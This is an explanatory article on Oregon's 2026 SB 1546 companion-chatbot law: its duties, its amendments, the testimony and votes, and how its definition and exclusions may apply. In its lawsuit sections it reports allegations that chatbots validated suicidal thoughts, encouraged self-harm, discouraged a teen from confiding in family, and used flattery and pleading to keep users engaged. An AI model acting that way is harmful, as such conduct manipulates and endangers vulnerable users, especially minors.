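# Oregon's SB 1546: the 2026 law on AI companion chatbots and the right to sue under it

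## What is Oregon's SB 1546, and why was it passed?

Senate Bill 1546 is an Oregon law on AI companions, chatbots that simulate a lasting, human-like relationship with their users. The final text passed by both chambers, *Senate Bill 1546* (Oregon Legislative Assembly, 2026), applies to operators, meaning anyone who controls an AI companion or its platform, or who makes either available to users in Oregon. If a reasonable person would believe the chatbot was human, the operator must post a clear notice that it is not. The operator must also have a published procedure for detecting expressions of suicidal or self-harm thoughts and referring the user to 988, the national crisis lifeline. When the operator knows or has reason to believe that a user is under 18, its further duties include reminding the user to take a break at least every three hours and taking reasonable measures against sexual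 content, simulated romance and emotional pressure to keep talking. Each year the operator must publish a count of its crisis referrals. Anyone harmed by a violation can sue.

As of December 6, 2026, the law has been enacted but is not yet in force. Governor Tina Kotek signed it on March 31, it became Chapter 85 of the state's 2026 laws, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the legislative record in FastDemocracy's *Relating to artificial intelligence companions* (2026). Some accounts still available are outdated or wrong. When Frost (2026) introduced a public radio interview with one of the sponsors on March 25, in *Oregon lawmakers among the first to pass protections for kids using chatbots*, the bill was still waiting for the governor, and the page still describes it that way. A May press release, Lines for Life's *Governor Highlights Oregon Law Requiring AI Companion Apps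 to Connect Teens* (2026), wrongly describes the duties as already binding. It also states that operators report their referral figures to the Oregon Health Authority, but the enrolled text instead requires them to post the figures on a public website.

A private right of action lets individuals sue over violations of a statute. Without one, enforcement generally falls to a public official such as the state attorney general.

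Statutory damages are a sum set by the legislature that a plaintiff can recover without proving a loss of that size. Under SB 1546, the sum is $1,000 per violation, and a plaintiff whose actual damages are higher recovers those instead.

### What a companion chatbot is

A chatbot is a program that answers typed or spoken messages in ordinary language. Current chatbots run on a large language model, which is software that has learned from vast amounts of text to produce a plausible continuation of the text it receives. On its own, such a model retains nothing between conversations and has no fixed character, so companion services add a memory and a consistent character.

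The character comes from a persona, which consists of a name, a history and a way of talking. The service passes the persona to the model as standing instructions along with the user's messages. Character.AI, a company that two former Google engineers founded in 2021, lets people create and talk to characters from real life or fiction. The service also saves details from earlier sessions and supplies them to the model when the user comes back, so someone who mentioned a quarrel with a sister on Monday may get a question about it on Wednesday. The user feels known by someone who is awake at any hour and never has troubles of their own.

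Some experts say that chatbots encourage emotional bonds by acting human, holding long conversations and recalling personal information, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*. Nieubuurt (2026), a legislative analyst, told Oregon legislators much the same in *SB 1546 B Staff Measure Summary*, and added that children and teenagers are especially likely to trust a chatbot that communicates like a friend or confidant. Senator Lisa Reynolds, the sponsor in the radio interview, gave the example of a chatbot that tells a user its heart is breaking when the user says it is time to sign off. The enrolled text directly addresses that behavior when the user is a minor.

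A general-purpose chatbot, such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, helps with many tasks, including homework, programming, drafting letters and looking things up. It differs from a companion chatbot more in purpose than in technology, since the same kind of model can do both jobs and general-purpose assistants can also remember users and play characters. People grow attached to them too. Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on 'The Rise of AI Companions'* describes a survey in which 27% of American adults who use the internet reported significant emotional or social interactions with AI systems, and the systems it names are ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Copilot. The distinction matters in Oregon because the law's definition depends on whether a chatbot simulates a relationship, while the death that prompted the bill followed months of conversation with ChatGPT.

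### The deaths and the lawsuits

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide on April 11, 2025. That August, his parents sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in San Francisco Superior Court for wrongful death, strict products liability and negligence (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, 2025). According to the family's lawyers, Edelson (2026), the parents allege that the chatbot cultivated a psychological dependence in their son, validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family. They also allege that OpenAI's systems detected how serious the conversations had become but let them continue because the company put engagement first (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI denies that its products were responsible for the death.

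If the allegation about detection is right, the failure came after the software had identified the danger. The protocol Oregon requires also covers that stage, because it must establish what further intervention follows when a user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after receiving a referral.

Reynolds told Frost's listeners as fact that ChatGPT had encouraged Raine to keep his thoughts private, but this is his family's claim, and no jury has yet considered it. California's newest chatbot statute, Adam's Law, commemorates Raine, a teenager who died after consulting ChatGPT, according to Forlini (2026) in *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift*.

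The case of Sewell Setzer III is older and concerns a product much closer to the one the Oregon law describes. Setzer, who was 14, had sexualized conversations with a Character.AI persona based on *Game of Thrones* before he died by suicide. In October 2024 his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google in federal court in Florida. Google had rehired the founders and licensed some of the company's technology. Kristin Bride, an Oregon campaigner who has worked alongside Garcia, alleged in the same radio interview that the chatbot had encouraged Setzer to end his life.

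No court will decide Garcia's claims unless her case reopens. A January 7, 2026 filing showed that the defendants had agreed to settle with Garcia, and they also settled four more cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, according to ABC 17 News. By Nolan's account, one of the settled suits concerned a 17-year-old whose chatbot allegedly encouraged self-harm and suggested that murdering one's parents was a reasonable response to limits on screen time. The filings contain no admission of liability, and the parties did not disclose terms. The Florida court dismissed Garcia's suit and gave the two sides 90 days to finalize the agreement or reopen the case for good cause, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). Companies may settle to avoid the cost and publicity of a trial, so the agreements are weak evidence about what the chatbots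 did. Character.AI had already announced in October 2025 that it would bar users under 18 from open-ended chats with its personas.

Oregon's bill had its first reading on February 2, 2026, less than four weeks after that filing. A San Francisco judge had just ordered that 13 lawsuits against OpenAI, including Raine's, be coordinated, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). By December 1 the group had grown to 33, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Much of the litigation depends on whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI argues that it is a service, which would exempt it from the stricter standards of product liability law. The families argue that design choices, such as putting emotional intimacy ahead of safety, are product defects.

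The figure of 33 understates the total because it covers one coordinated proceeding against one company, leaving out the Character.AI cases and the suits brought by states. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 and that eight more state attorneys general followed on October 14. The eight mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims that its products were safe, and they cite the chatbot's flattery of users and mimicry of human emotion as ways of building dependency. These suits came months after Oregon's vote and played no part in it, but they show that public officials can sue chatbot companies without a law specific to companion chatbots. SB 1546 adds a set of specific duties and lets a private person sue an operator that breaches one.

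### How many people use companions

Legislators also had figures from an October 2025 survey by Harvard Business Review, Gallup and the Walton Family Foundation, which Nieubuurt cited. It found that three in four young adults had used an AI chatbot in the previous month. Roughly a third had turned to AI for help with their personal lives, including "advice about relationships or life decisions". One in four used chatbots "as a friend", and one in ten had used one as a romantic partner.

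EMARKETER's *Study shows Gen Z relies on AI for work* reports a survey of nearly 2,500 American adults aged 18 to 28, in which 74% used AI, 23% used it for friendship and 10% used it for romance. Respondents were far more likely to use it as a replacement for Google (65%) or for tasks at work (52%) than for friendship or romance. According to Wheatley Institute's *Secret Soulmates*, the romance figure counts anyone who interacts with an AI girlfriend or boyfriend at least once a month, which is a much lower bar than a partnership. The institute, at Brigham Young University, found a slightly higher rate in its own survey, where 15% of young adults who were dating, engaged or married regularly talked to a chatbot that simulated a romantic partner.

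The Gallup survey included no minors, but the law's longest list of duties concerns them. The best-known figure for teenagers comes from the nonprofit Common Sense Media, which found in July 2025 that 72% of American teens had tried AI companions and that more than half used them regularly. Nolan cites this figure, and Lines for Life used similar numbers in its press release. The figure is now well over a year old, which is a long time in this market, and the 72% counts teenagers who tried a companion only once.

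More recent figures for adults come from the Elon University survey, which ran from May 18 to 22, 2026. Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) reports that a third of those who used AI for social, emotional and personal purposes considered it a friend, and 59% agreed that it gave them the support they needed. All of these figures measure use, and they suggest that the legislature was dealing with a common habit. They don't show how often that habit becomes dangerous.

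### Who brought the bill

Reynolds, a Democrat from Portland, is also a practicing pediatrician. She told Frost's program that she had been hearing from patients about manipulative chatbots, and that most parents had no idea this was happening. They pictured chatbots helping with homework, and perhaps found a friendship with one a little cute. Then she read about Adam Raine in *The New York Times*. She raised the issue with Dwight Holton, the head of Lines for Life, a Portland suicide prevention nonprofit that runs YouthLine, where trained teenagers answer calls, texts and chats from other teenagers. Holton's organization saw a user confiding in a chatbot as a chance to bring in a person. The referral rules in the enrolled text reflect that view by letting a chatbot send users under 25 to an accredited youthline instead of 988.

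Bride supported SB 1546 in large part because it lets families sue, which she called the only way to make companies think before they release a dangerous product. Reynolds agreed that a law without that right would have no real force. Bride's son Carson died by suicide in 2020, at 16, after classmates bullied him through anonymous apps that worked with Snapchat. No chatbot was involved. Bride spent about five years in court against the maker of one of those apps, a delay she blames on Section 230, the federal law that shields online platforms from most liability for what their users post.

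Holton brought Reynolds SB 243, a bill California had passed the year before that required companion chatbots to have a protocol for suicidal users. The Senate's interim committee on early childhood and behavioral health put forward an Oregon version for the 2026 session. At a hearing, an adviser for the American Psychological Association asked senators to imagine a five-year-old's teddy bear that talked, knew the child's name and told the child what to do. Reynolds replied that everyone in the room was "pretty much horrified".

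## How did the bill change before it became law?

The bill before the Senate in early February 2026 was much broader than the one Kotek signed. It could have applied to most chatbots, and it would have made them end any conversation about suicide. Legislators amended it twice in the 31 days between its first reading and final passage. The Senate made most of the changes in mid-February, after talks with the technology industry, and the House made a smaller one at the end of the month. Neither chamber changed the right to sue.

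| | Introduced (February 2) | Senate version (February 16) | House version (February 27), now law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software covered | Able to do any one of four things | Designed to simulate a lasting relationship, and meets three conditions | Same as Senate |
| Notice that the user is talking to AI | Before each response | If a reasonable person would believe it was human | Same as Senate |
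| When a user expresses suicidal thoughts | Refer to a crisis service and interrupt immediately | Refer to 988 or a youthline, repeat while the thoughts continue, and intervene further | Refer to 988 or a youthline; if the thoughts continue, intervene further using clinical best practices |
| Break reminders for minors | At least every hour | At least every three hours | Same as Senate |
| Yearly count of referrals | Sent to the Oregon Health Authority | Posted on a public website | Same as Senate |
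| Right to sue | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | Unchanged | Unchanged |

### What the Senate rewrote

The first printed version of the bill defined an AI companion as software that could do any one of four things: mimic social interaction well enough to meet some of a user's social needs, use past conversations to give an impression of continuity, keep up a human-like personality as circumstances changed, or generate output that could influence a person's behavior or surroundings. Because even a recipe suggestion can influence what someone does next, the fourth criterion would probably have covered any general-purpose chatbot that didn't fall within an exception, such as the one for software used solely for customer service or productivity.

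The Senate version, the Oregon Legislature's *A-Engrossed Senate Bill 1546* (2026), covers only systems designed to simulate a relationship ("engrossed" means reprinted with amendments). These systems must also remember the user, raise emotional topics unprompted and keep up a personal dialogue. A system has to meet all three of these conditions, whereas under the introduced bill it had to meet only one of four.

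Several duties became lighter at the same time. The notice no longer had to appear before every reply, and operators no longer had to warn minors that a chatbot might be unsuitable for them. The introduced bill required the protocol to prevent content that "could cause" suicidal thoughts or self-harm, while the Senate version referred to content that "encourages" them. The difference could matter in court, because a bleak story might worsen a user's state of mind without encouraging either. The bans on manipulating minors also became weaker. The introduced bill prohibited an operator from making a chatbot plead with a child to stay, but the Senate version required only reasonable measures to prevent it.

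The Senate added duties to protect minors that were not in the introduced bill. It required operators to take reasonable measures to prevent chatbots from claiming to be sentient, simulating emotional dependence or romantic interest, or role-playing romances between adults and minors.

The Senate version removed the state health authority's role. The authority would have received each operator's yearly report, had the power to set the report's format, and published a summary. Instead, operators post their own figures, and no agency tells them how to count.

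The section on lawsuits has the same wording in every version of the bill. But it allows suits over violations of the bill's duties, so by removing or softening some of those duties, the Senate also reduced what users could sue over.

### The negotiations with TechNet

TechNet is a technology trade group whose members include Google, Meta and Amazon. In the radio interview transcribed in Frost's article, Reynolds said that the bill's supporters had decided to involve the companies early. Reynolds's office, Lines for Life and the Transparency Coalition, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, exchanged drafts with TechNet. "We got them to neutral on this," Reynolds said.

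TechNet officials largely supported the bill but worried that Oregon would require more frequent notifications than other states, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Oregon looks to regulate AI chatbots* (2026). Rose Feliciano, the group's director for the Northwest, told the station that a coalition of companies wanted clear definitions and clear requirements for notifications and guardrails. The station reported that legislators had since amended the bill to match other states' notification rules.

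That explains the three-hour reminders and probably the narrower notice. Feliciano's remark about definitions is weaker evidence that the companies also wanted a tighter description of what the bill covered. It is unclear who asked for the change from "could cause" to "encourages" or for the removal of the health authority. TechNet sent someone to speak for about two minutes at a Senate hearing and a minute and a half at a House hearing, and it is not on FastDemocracy's list of written testimony.

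The Senate committee settled its version in a single day, February 12. That morning it adopted a first amendment 5-0 and began moving the bill toward the full Senate. The Oregon Legislature's *Senate Committee on Early Childhood and Behavioral Health* (2026) shows that the committee then withdrew that motion and, before adjourning, voted 5-0 to reconsider the amendment. The log doesn't include a reason. The committee met again at 1 p.m. and rescinded the amendment, also 5-0. It adopted a second one, time-stamped 12:27 p.m. in FastDemocracy's record.

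The first amendment already contained the main concessions. *SB 1546 -1 Staff Measure Summary* (Hart, 2026) lists both the reasonable-person test for the notice and the public website report among its provisions. The change of plan over lunch therefore doesn't explain why the introduced bill was weakened.

### Who testified, and what they argued

The Senate committee first heard from invited experts on February 3. Mandy McLean, a researcher, told the senators that social media captures attention, but that AI systems do something more fundamental and "engage the human attachment system", according to Willamette Week's *New Guardrails for AI Companions Could Be Coming to Oregon*. McLean's slides cited an open letter in which more than 1,000 mental health professionals and academics called for safeguards on AI companions for minors. The letter is evidence that professionals were concerned, but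 not that any particular safeguard works.

Holton, of Lines for Life, told the committee that most young people who contact the crisis service do so by text, and that they first ask how they can know they are not talking to AI. Volunteers already have to convince people in crisis every day that they are talking to a person, Holton said, and it isn't easy. Holton did not oppose the technology, and said that Lines for Life uses AI to review calls and to simulate callers for training.

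Nine people spoke at the public hearing on February 5, including a psychologist, a father from Washington, a former educator, a Lines for Life volunteer and two founders of OR Unplugged, according to the Oregon Legislature's log. Feliciano spoke last. At the House committee's hearing on February 24, Reynolds and three representatives spoke first in support of the bill, according to the Oregon Legislature's *House Committee on Behavioral Health* (2026). Bride, Holton, a YouthLine volunteer and Peter Brown of TechNet followed. The logs list names and times but not arguments. Nieubuurt lists what the House members discussed, including examples of chatbots' exchanges with suicidal young people and the chance to intervene at such moments.

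Of the 29 pieces of written testimony in FastDemocracy's list that state a position, 27 support the bill and two are neutral. Some people wrote more than once, so the 27 came from a smaller number of supporters.

After the Senate vote, supporters circulated *Please Support SB 1546*, a Lines for Life flyer that describes the bill as a collaboration with TechNet and says it had "no known opposition". The flyer cites a finding by the group Parents Together of harmful conduct about once every five minutes in more than 50 hours of chatbot interactions, but doesn't explain what counted as harmful. It also reports that 28% of American teenagers use chatbots daily and that 20% had seriously considered attempting suicide as of 2023, but these figures don't establish that chatbot use contributes to suicidal thoughts.

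Representative April Dobson, who carried the bill on the House floor, said that legislators could not repeat with AI the mistakes they had made with social media, according to the Oregon Legislature's *Legislature Acts on Mounting Concerns Over AI and Youth Mental Health* (2026). Representative Cyrus Javadi made a narrower case, saying that companies could go on building companions if they were open about what a user was talking to and acted responsibly in a crisis.

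### The votes against

Two senators opposed the bill. One of them, Diane Linthicum, cast the only vote against it in the Senate committee, which approved it 4-1 (Hart, 2026, *SB 1546 A Staff Measure Summary*). That morning, Linthicum had spoken for about two minutes, heard from Jai Jaisimha of the Transparency Coalition, and then supported the first amendment to the bill. Neither the log nor Hart's summary records a reason for the later vote.

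The full Senate passed the bill 26-1 on February 19, with three members excused. According to Tech Jack Solutions' *Oregon Legislature Passes First AI Chatbot Safety Law of 2026* (2026), the vote against came from Noah Robinson, a Republican from Cave Junction, who supported the bill's intent but worried about legislating for such a fast-moving technology. This account rests on that one weak source, which gets one of the bill's provisions wrong. The roll calls are consistent with Robinson voting no, since they don't list him among the senators who voted yes.

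Robinson's objection has some merit, because a definition written around today's companion chatbots may fit later products badly, though the legislature could amend it. Nobody seems to have argued on the public record that the duties themselves were wrong or that the right to sue was too generous.

### The House amendment and final passage

The House changed only the protocol for responding to suicidal thoughts. Under the Senate version, a chatbot had to keep giving out crisis line details until the user stopped expressing such thoughts. If the user was under 25, the operator then had to apply the rules for minors to the rest of their interactions. For example, a 24-year-old who had mentioned suicide would have received the break reminders meant for minors. The Oregon Legislature's *B-Engrossed Senate Bill 1546* (2026), which includes the House changes, contains neither rule.

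The Senate version required operators to repeat referrals and to provide additional intervention informed by clinical practice. The House dropped the repeated referrals but kept a duty to intervene further, using clinical best practices, when a referral has not been enough. This change gave operators more room to follow clinical advice, but it also removed a rule that a user could easily have checked from a transcript.

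The House committee approved the amended bill 8-0 on February 26, and the full House passed it 52-0 on March 4, with eight members excused. The sponsors announced the same day that the bill was on its way to the governor, but this was not the case until March 5.

The Senate passed the bill on February 19, and the House then amended it. Both chambers must approve the same text before a bill can go to the governor, so the Senate held a final vote on March 5 to accept the House's changes and pass the amended bill. The closing lines of the Oregon Legislature's *Enrolled Senate Bill 1546* (2026) list the dates of the House vote and both Senate votes, with the March 5 vote marked "repassed."

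FastDemocracy lists 28 senators as voting in favor on March 5, omitting only Linthicum and Robinson. AI Law Wiki's *Oregon SB 1546 AI Companion Law 2026* gives the result as 28-2. Reynolds also spoke of two no votes "out of 90 folks who voted", but the legislature has 90 seats in total, and eight representatives were excused.

### Summaries that describe an earlier version

Several published accounts still describe duties that the Senate removed in February. The most misleading is probably Baker Botts' *Oregon SB 1546*, because it is a law firm's advice to companies and cites the enrolled text. It lists three requirements from the introduced bill: a duty to interrupt conversations about suicide, hourly reminders for minors and annual reports to the Oregon Health Authority. But its definition of an AI companion comes from the amended bill. It also cites sections 4 and 6, although the law has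 only two sections.

The law allows an operator to choose interruption as its further intervention but does not require it. Baker Botts mistakenly calls mandatory interruption unique to Oregon. This mistake could cost a company money, because Baker Botts also suggests that companies confirm their suppliers can detect suicidal messages well enough to provide interruption.

*Oregon's New AI Companion Law*, by another law firm, Miller Nash, also includes interruption, but it describes the three-hour reminders and the public reports correctly. Jefferson Public Radio's article reports the committee's vote on the amended bill but describes interruption and the warning about unsuitability for minors as if both were still in it. Tech Jack Solutions, like the Lines for Life press release in May, says operators report to the health authority.

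Troutman Pepper Locke's *Oregon Legislature Passes Bill Regulating Consumer-Facing Interactive AI* (2026) is more reliable and follows the final text closely. However, it wrongly describes the youthline referral for users under 25 as mandatory, when the law makes it an alternative to 988.

The summary at the top of both amended versions of the bill can mislead readers. It still refers to preventing output that "could cause" suicidal thoughts, while the text below it uses the narrower "encourages".

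## Which chatbots and which companies does the law cover?

SB 1546 almost certainly covers apps sold as artificial friends or partners, and almost certainly doesn't cover a shop's customer service bot. It is less clear whether it covers ChatGPT, the product in the case that prompted the bill. Companies can't ask a regulator whether the law covers them, because it gives no agency the power to issue rules on that question. Judges will have to decide it in individual lawsuits.

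### The definition of an AI companion

In the Oregon Legislative Assembly's enrolled text, an AI companion is a system that uses artificial intelligence, or algorithms that recognize emotion, and that is "designed to simulate a sustained, human-like" relationship or companionship with its user, whether platonic, intimate or romantic. It has to do this by three means:

- retaining information from earlier interactions or sessions, and from the user's preferences, to personalize the conversation and keep the user engaged;
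- asking unprompted questions that are not direct responses to the user's input and that suggest or concern emotional topics; and
- sustaining an ongoing dialog about matters that are personal to the user.

The word "and" joins the three elements, so a system must have all three to count as an AI companion. The relationship can be platonic.

The memory condition probably excludes a chatbot that remembers nothing from one conversation to the next. A plaintiff could argue that "prior interactions" include earlier messages in the same conversation, but almost every chatbot keeps track of those, so the condition would then exclude almost no chatbots.

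The condition about unprompted questions may exclude more than it first appears to, because chatbots mostly write in reply to users. If a user writes that her father is ill and the chatbot asks how she is coping, the topic is emotional, but the question looks like a direct response to her message. If the app messages her the next morning to ask whether she slept, that question is unprompted. A chatbot that answers her question about train times and then asks about her father falls between these cases, though most people would probably call that question unprompted too.

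The law doesn't define "emotional topics" or "personal to the user". Troutman Pepper Locke asks whether a loan application is emotional or personal because of its subject, or only when a particular user treats it that way, perhaps by typing exclamation points. The law also doesn't define "sustained", "human-like", "companionship" or "designed", and most disputes are likely to be about what "designed" means.

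### Design and use

People can form relationships with chatbots that weren't designed for that purpose. In March 2026, the family of Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old from Florida who died by suicide, sued Google. According to NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026), Gavalas had developed a relationship with Gemini, the company's general-purpose chatbot. In a similar case under Oregon's law, the plaintiff would have to show that the company designed its chatbot to simulate a relationship, not just that the user had formed one. By the same logic, a companion app would still count as a companion chatbot if a teenager used it only for algebra.

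Evidence of design could come from the standing instructions that give a chatbot its character, from advertising, or from internal documents about the product's purpose. Training makes the question harder because developers don't directly write a language model's manner. *Chatbot Companions*, slides the Transparency Coalition presented in support of the bill, lists learning from human engagement among the steps in building a companion. If users reward warmth and the model gradually becomes clingy, the law doesn't make clear whether "designed" refers to what the makers intended or what they ended up building. A company that measured the effect and kept it would find it much harder to deny design than one that tried to remove it.

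The definition also has a grammatical error, describing "a system" that uses AI or algorithms "and that are designed to simulate" a relationship. The plural "are" seems to refer to the AI and algorithms rather than the system. A company that runs a companion app on a licensed, general-purpose model could argue that the app is exempt because nobody designed the model for companionship. Baker Botts quotes the passage with "are" changed to "is", which applies the phrase to the whole system. A court would very likely read it the same way, since the other reading would exempt an obvious companion merely because its maker had licensed the model.

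### How Oregon courts read a statute

Oregon judges interpret a statute by starting with its text and context, then considering its legislative history (the record of how the legislature made it). They turn to general maxims of interpretation only if the meaning is still unclear. The Oregon Supreme Court set out the current form of this method in *State v. Gaines* (Linder, 2009).

The case concerned a jail inmate who refused three times to go downstairs to be photographed. A trial court convicted her of obstructing the government by "physical interference or obstacle". The Court of Appeals upheld the conviction, reasoning that failing to move one's body is physical. Linder replied that this took the word "physical" in isolation, and that the phrase as a whole meant putting or leaving something in the way, which didn't include staying put. The court reversed the conviction.

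That approach helps with Oregon's undefined words. SB 1546 uses "emotional topics" in describing how a machine simulates a relationship, so the phrase more naturally means the questions a friend or partner would ask, though on its own it could include choosing a wedding dress. A shop's chatbot that asks for the wedding date so the dress arrives on time would not seem to fit that meaning.

*Gaines* also settled when judges may consider legislative history. Under a 1993 ruling, they could do so only if the text was ambiguous. The legislature changed the rules in 2001, and parties can now offer the history even when the text seems plain. According to the annotations in the Oregon Legislature's *Chapter 174*, a court must consider the history that a party offers but decides how much weight to give it. If the text can have only one meaning, the court gives no weight to history that suggests another.

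Courts still use this method. *State v. Fernandez* (2025) applied it to a statute on criminal appeals, and in April the Oregon Supreme Court (2026) used it in a dispute over whether a trailer is a "vehicle". In that case, the state argued for a definition covering things "designed or primarily used" for transport. SB 1546 has a similar test based on design, but none based on primary use. If its drafters had wanted to cover any chatbot that people mainly use for companionship, they could have added a few words.

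### What the law excludes

Even a system that meets the definition can escape through one of three exclusions.

#### Software with a listed purpose

The broadest exclusion covers software that operates "solely" for certain purposes: customer service or support, patient or resident care services in a facility, education, financial services, business operations, productivity, information analysis, internal research and technical assistance. "Education" appears twice in the list, the second time directly after "financial services or", so the drafters may have meant financial education. Software that serves only these purposes is exempt even if it can hold a fluent conversation.

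Lawyers are likely to disagree about the word "solely". Troutman asks whether a customer service bot still qualifies if it remembers people and raises emotional topics. A plaintiff would argue that the friendly talk is a second purpose, and the company would answer that it is only a way of delivering the service. The company's argument is stronger because the text refers to the software's purpose, not its features.

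However, the exclusion depends on how the software "operates", while the main definition depends on how it was designed, so a company could lose the exclusion through an update. Baker Botts warns that suppliers may add personalization and emotional engagement to a tool without the specific approval of the company using it, and the law's wording supports that warning.

The exclusion matters most for software that simulates a relationship in order to do something on the list, such as a talking companion that a nursing home provides for its residents or a tutor with the personality of a friend. The relationship is then a means to care or education, which may still be the software's sole purpose. The argument that a tutor's purpose is solely education becomes much weaker if it keeps chatting about the student's love life after the lesson. A bot that isn't designed to simulate a relationship falls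 outside the law even without the exclusion.

A plaintiff could argue that the legislature exempted customer service bots because the definition might otherwise cover them. This argument has some force, but the exemption dates from the introduced bill, which had a far broader definition. When the Senate narrowed the definition, it kept the exemption and added others for care, education and financial services. These exemptions look more like a precaution than evidence that the new definition covers ordinary business software.

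#### Video games

The video game exclusion covers software that lets users interact only with the game's features and does not respond to input about mental health, self-harm, sexually explicit conduct or other topics unrelated to the game.

Under this wording, if a player tells a game character that she wants to hurt herself and the character refers her to the 988 crisis line, the software has arguably responded to input about self-harm and lost the exemption. A developer could keep the exemption more safely by having the character ignore her. The legislature probably didn't want this, and a court could read "respond" to mean engaging with the subject. Even without the exemption, the character would be an AI companion only if it met the main definition.

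#### Voice devices

The remaining exclusion covers a stand-alone consumer electronic device that works as a speaker and voice command interface or acts as a voice-activated virtual assistant, such as an ordinary smart speaker. In the introduced bill, the exclusion applied only if the device did not do the things that made software a companion, but the Senate removed that condition. A smart speaker could now simulate a close friendship and still be exempt.

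The list has no exclusion for general-purpose chatbots. Nor is there one for small companies or for services that charge nothing.

### Six products put to the test

Each result in the table comes from applying the definition and then the exclusions to a typical product of that kind. Different features could change any of the results.

| Product | Designed to simulate a relationship? | All three means? | Exclusion? | Result |
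|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated companion app | Yes | Yes | None | Clear: covered |
| General-purpose chatbot with memory | Disputed | Depends on unprompted emotional questions | Probably none | Arguable: probably not covered |
| Patient-portal bot that asks about wellbeing | Probably not | Possibly | Possibly, as patient care | Arguable: probably not covered |
| Retailer's support bot | No | Rarely | Customer service | Clear: not covered |
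| Game character that discusses only the game | Sometimes | Rarely | Video games | Clear: not covered |
| Talking toy sold as a friend | Yes | Depends on its memory and questions | Disputed, as a voice device | Arguable: probably covered |

The companion app is the product the definition describes. A service meets every part of the test if it gives its character a name and a history, advertises it as a partner, and has it ask about a quarrel from two days earlier. A company could try to avoid the definition by keeping its characters from raising emotional subjects first, but that would make the product a noticeably worse companion.

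General-purpose chatbots now commonly remember past conversations, and they will discuss a user's marriage for as long as the user likes. Whether the law covers them therefore depends on the remaining conditions, which concern unprompted questions and the chatbot's design. A chatbot that only answers what people ask probably does not meet the condition about questions. One that sends check-in messages, or opens a new session by asking about last week's breakup, comes much closer to meeting it.

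The exclusion for productivity software is unlikely to help the maker, because people also use these assistants for bedtime stories and arguments about football, so "solely" doesn't fit. The maker would have to base its defense on the assistant's design. Terms of use that forbid romantic role-play would be useful evidence, unless the chatbot readily engaged in it anyway. If the families suing OpenAI in San Francisco prove their claims about ChatGPT's design, that could help a plaintiff in Oregon.

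The legislative history is mixed on whether the law covers general-purpose chatbots. A ChatGPT case prompted the bill, and the Transparency Coalition told legislators in its slides that a companion could be a product marketed as one or the "Companion Features of general purpose Chatbots". In their staff notes, Hart and Nieubuurt describe AI chatbots as generally "designed" to communicate like a friend. Jefferson Public Radio reported that the bill would apply to "AI programs such as ChatGPT".

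Most of this evidence is weaker than it looks. The slides covered the introduced bill, which defined companions by what software could do. The staff notes describe chatbots in general, and both carry a notice that the committee had not adopted them. A news report isn't evidence of what the legislature meant. The narrower "designed to simulate" test first appeared on February 11 in the Oregon Legislature's *Proposed Amendments to Senate Bill 1546* (2026), which the bill's sponsor, Senator Reynolds, requested. Reynolds told Frost's program that chatbots should "just stick with the math help" 20 days after the final vote, so the remark is little evidence of what legislators had agreed to.

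Makers of general-purpose chatbots have the better argument that the text doesn't cover their products, but the answer isn't clear. NPR reports that some state chatbot laws enacted in 2026 will exempt the majority of the most popular chatbots. Oregon's law has no explicit exemption of that kind, so companies have to argue that their products fall outside its definition.

Their legal position would be worse if they offered a friend or romantic partner as a character within the assistant. That character could itself be an AI companion, and the assistant's app would then be the platform that hosts it.

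Baker Botts gives the example of a patient-portal scheduling tool that, after an update, begins asking patients about their wellness. If it remembers a patient's last visit and asks how she has felt since, it may well use all three means, because health is a personal subject. But its makers probably designed it to collect medical information, and asking caring questions doesn't amount to simulating a relationship.

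The care exclusion is less certain protection. It applies to patient or resident care services "in a facility", but patients usually open a portal at home. If a patient's answers go to staff who treat her at a clinic, the portal's operator can argue that the software supports care in a facility wherever she uses it. A company that offers a mood-tracking companion chatbot but runs no facility would have a much harder time making that argument.

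Troutman is right that a retailer's bot may remember customers and ask unprompted questions to improve service. But "How do the boots fit?" isn't an emotional question in any ordinary sense, and if a court disagreed, the retailer could still rely on the customer service exclusion. Coverage would become arguable only if the retailer gave the bot a personality and designed it to seek out customers for companionship.

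A video game innkeeper who talks only about potions and dragons falls within the exclusion. The exclusion no longer applies if the developer gives the innkeeper a language model that will talk about anything, a memory of the player's life and a habit of asking about the player's day. The innkeeper would then probably count as a companion if the developer designed it to act as the player's friend.

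A toy bear that knows a child's name, remembers what the child said yesterday and asks about nightmares would meet the definition. The maker's best argument is that the exclusion for voice devices applies, since the bear is a consumer device with a speaker that responds to a voice. But a child mostly talks with the bear rather than giving it commands, and it is hard to call the bear a virtual assistant. A toy that needs a phone app to work may not be "stand-alone" either.

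Senators at the February hearing were asked to picture almost exactly this toy, which helps a plaintiff. But the bill before them had a narrower exclusion for voice devices. The Senate later removed the condition from that exclusion, which gave toy makers an argument they would not have had under the introduced bill.

### Is the definition broad or narrow?

Law firms have mostly warned that the law is broad. Troutman advises any business whose chatbot is available to Oregonians to make sure it either stays outside the law or complies fully. Baker Botts thinks the companies most likely to be caught off guard are ordinary businesses that have built AI into their services. Its examples include a financial planning bot that asks about life goals and a human resources assistant that asks new employees how they are adjusting. In *Pacific Northwest States Pass Companion Chatbot Legislation* (2026),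 MultiState sees uncertainty for any system that retains information about users and personalizes its responses.

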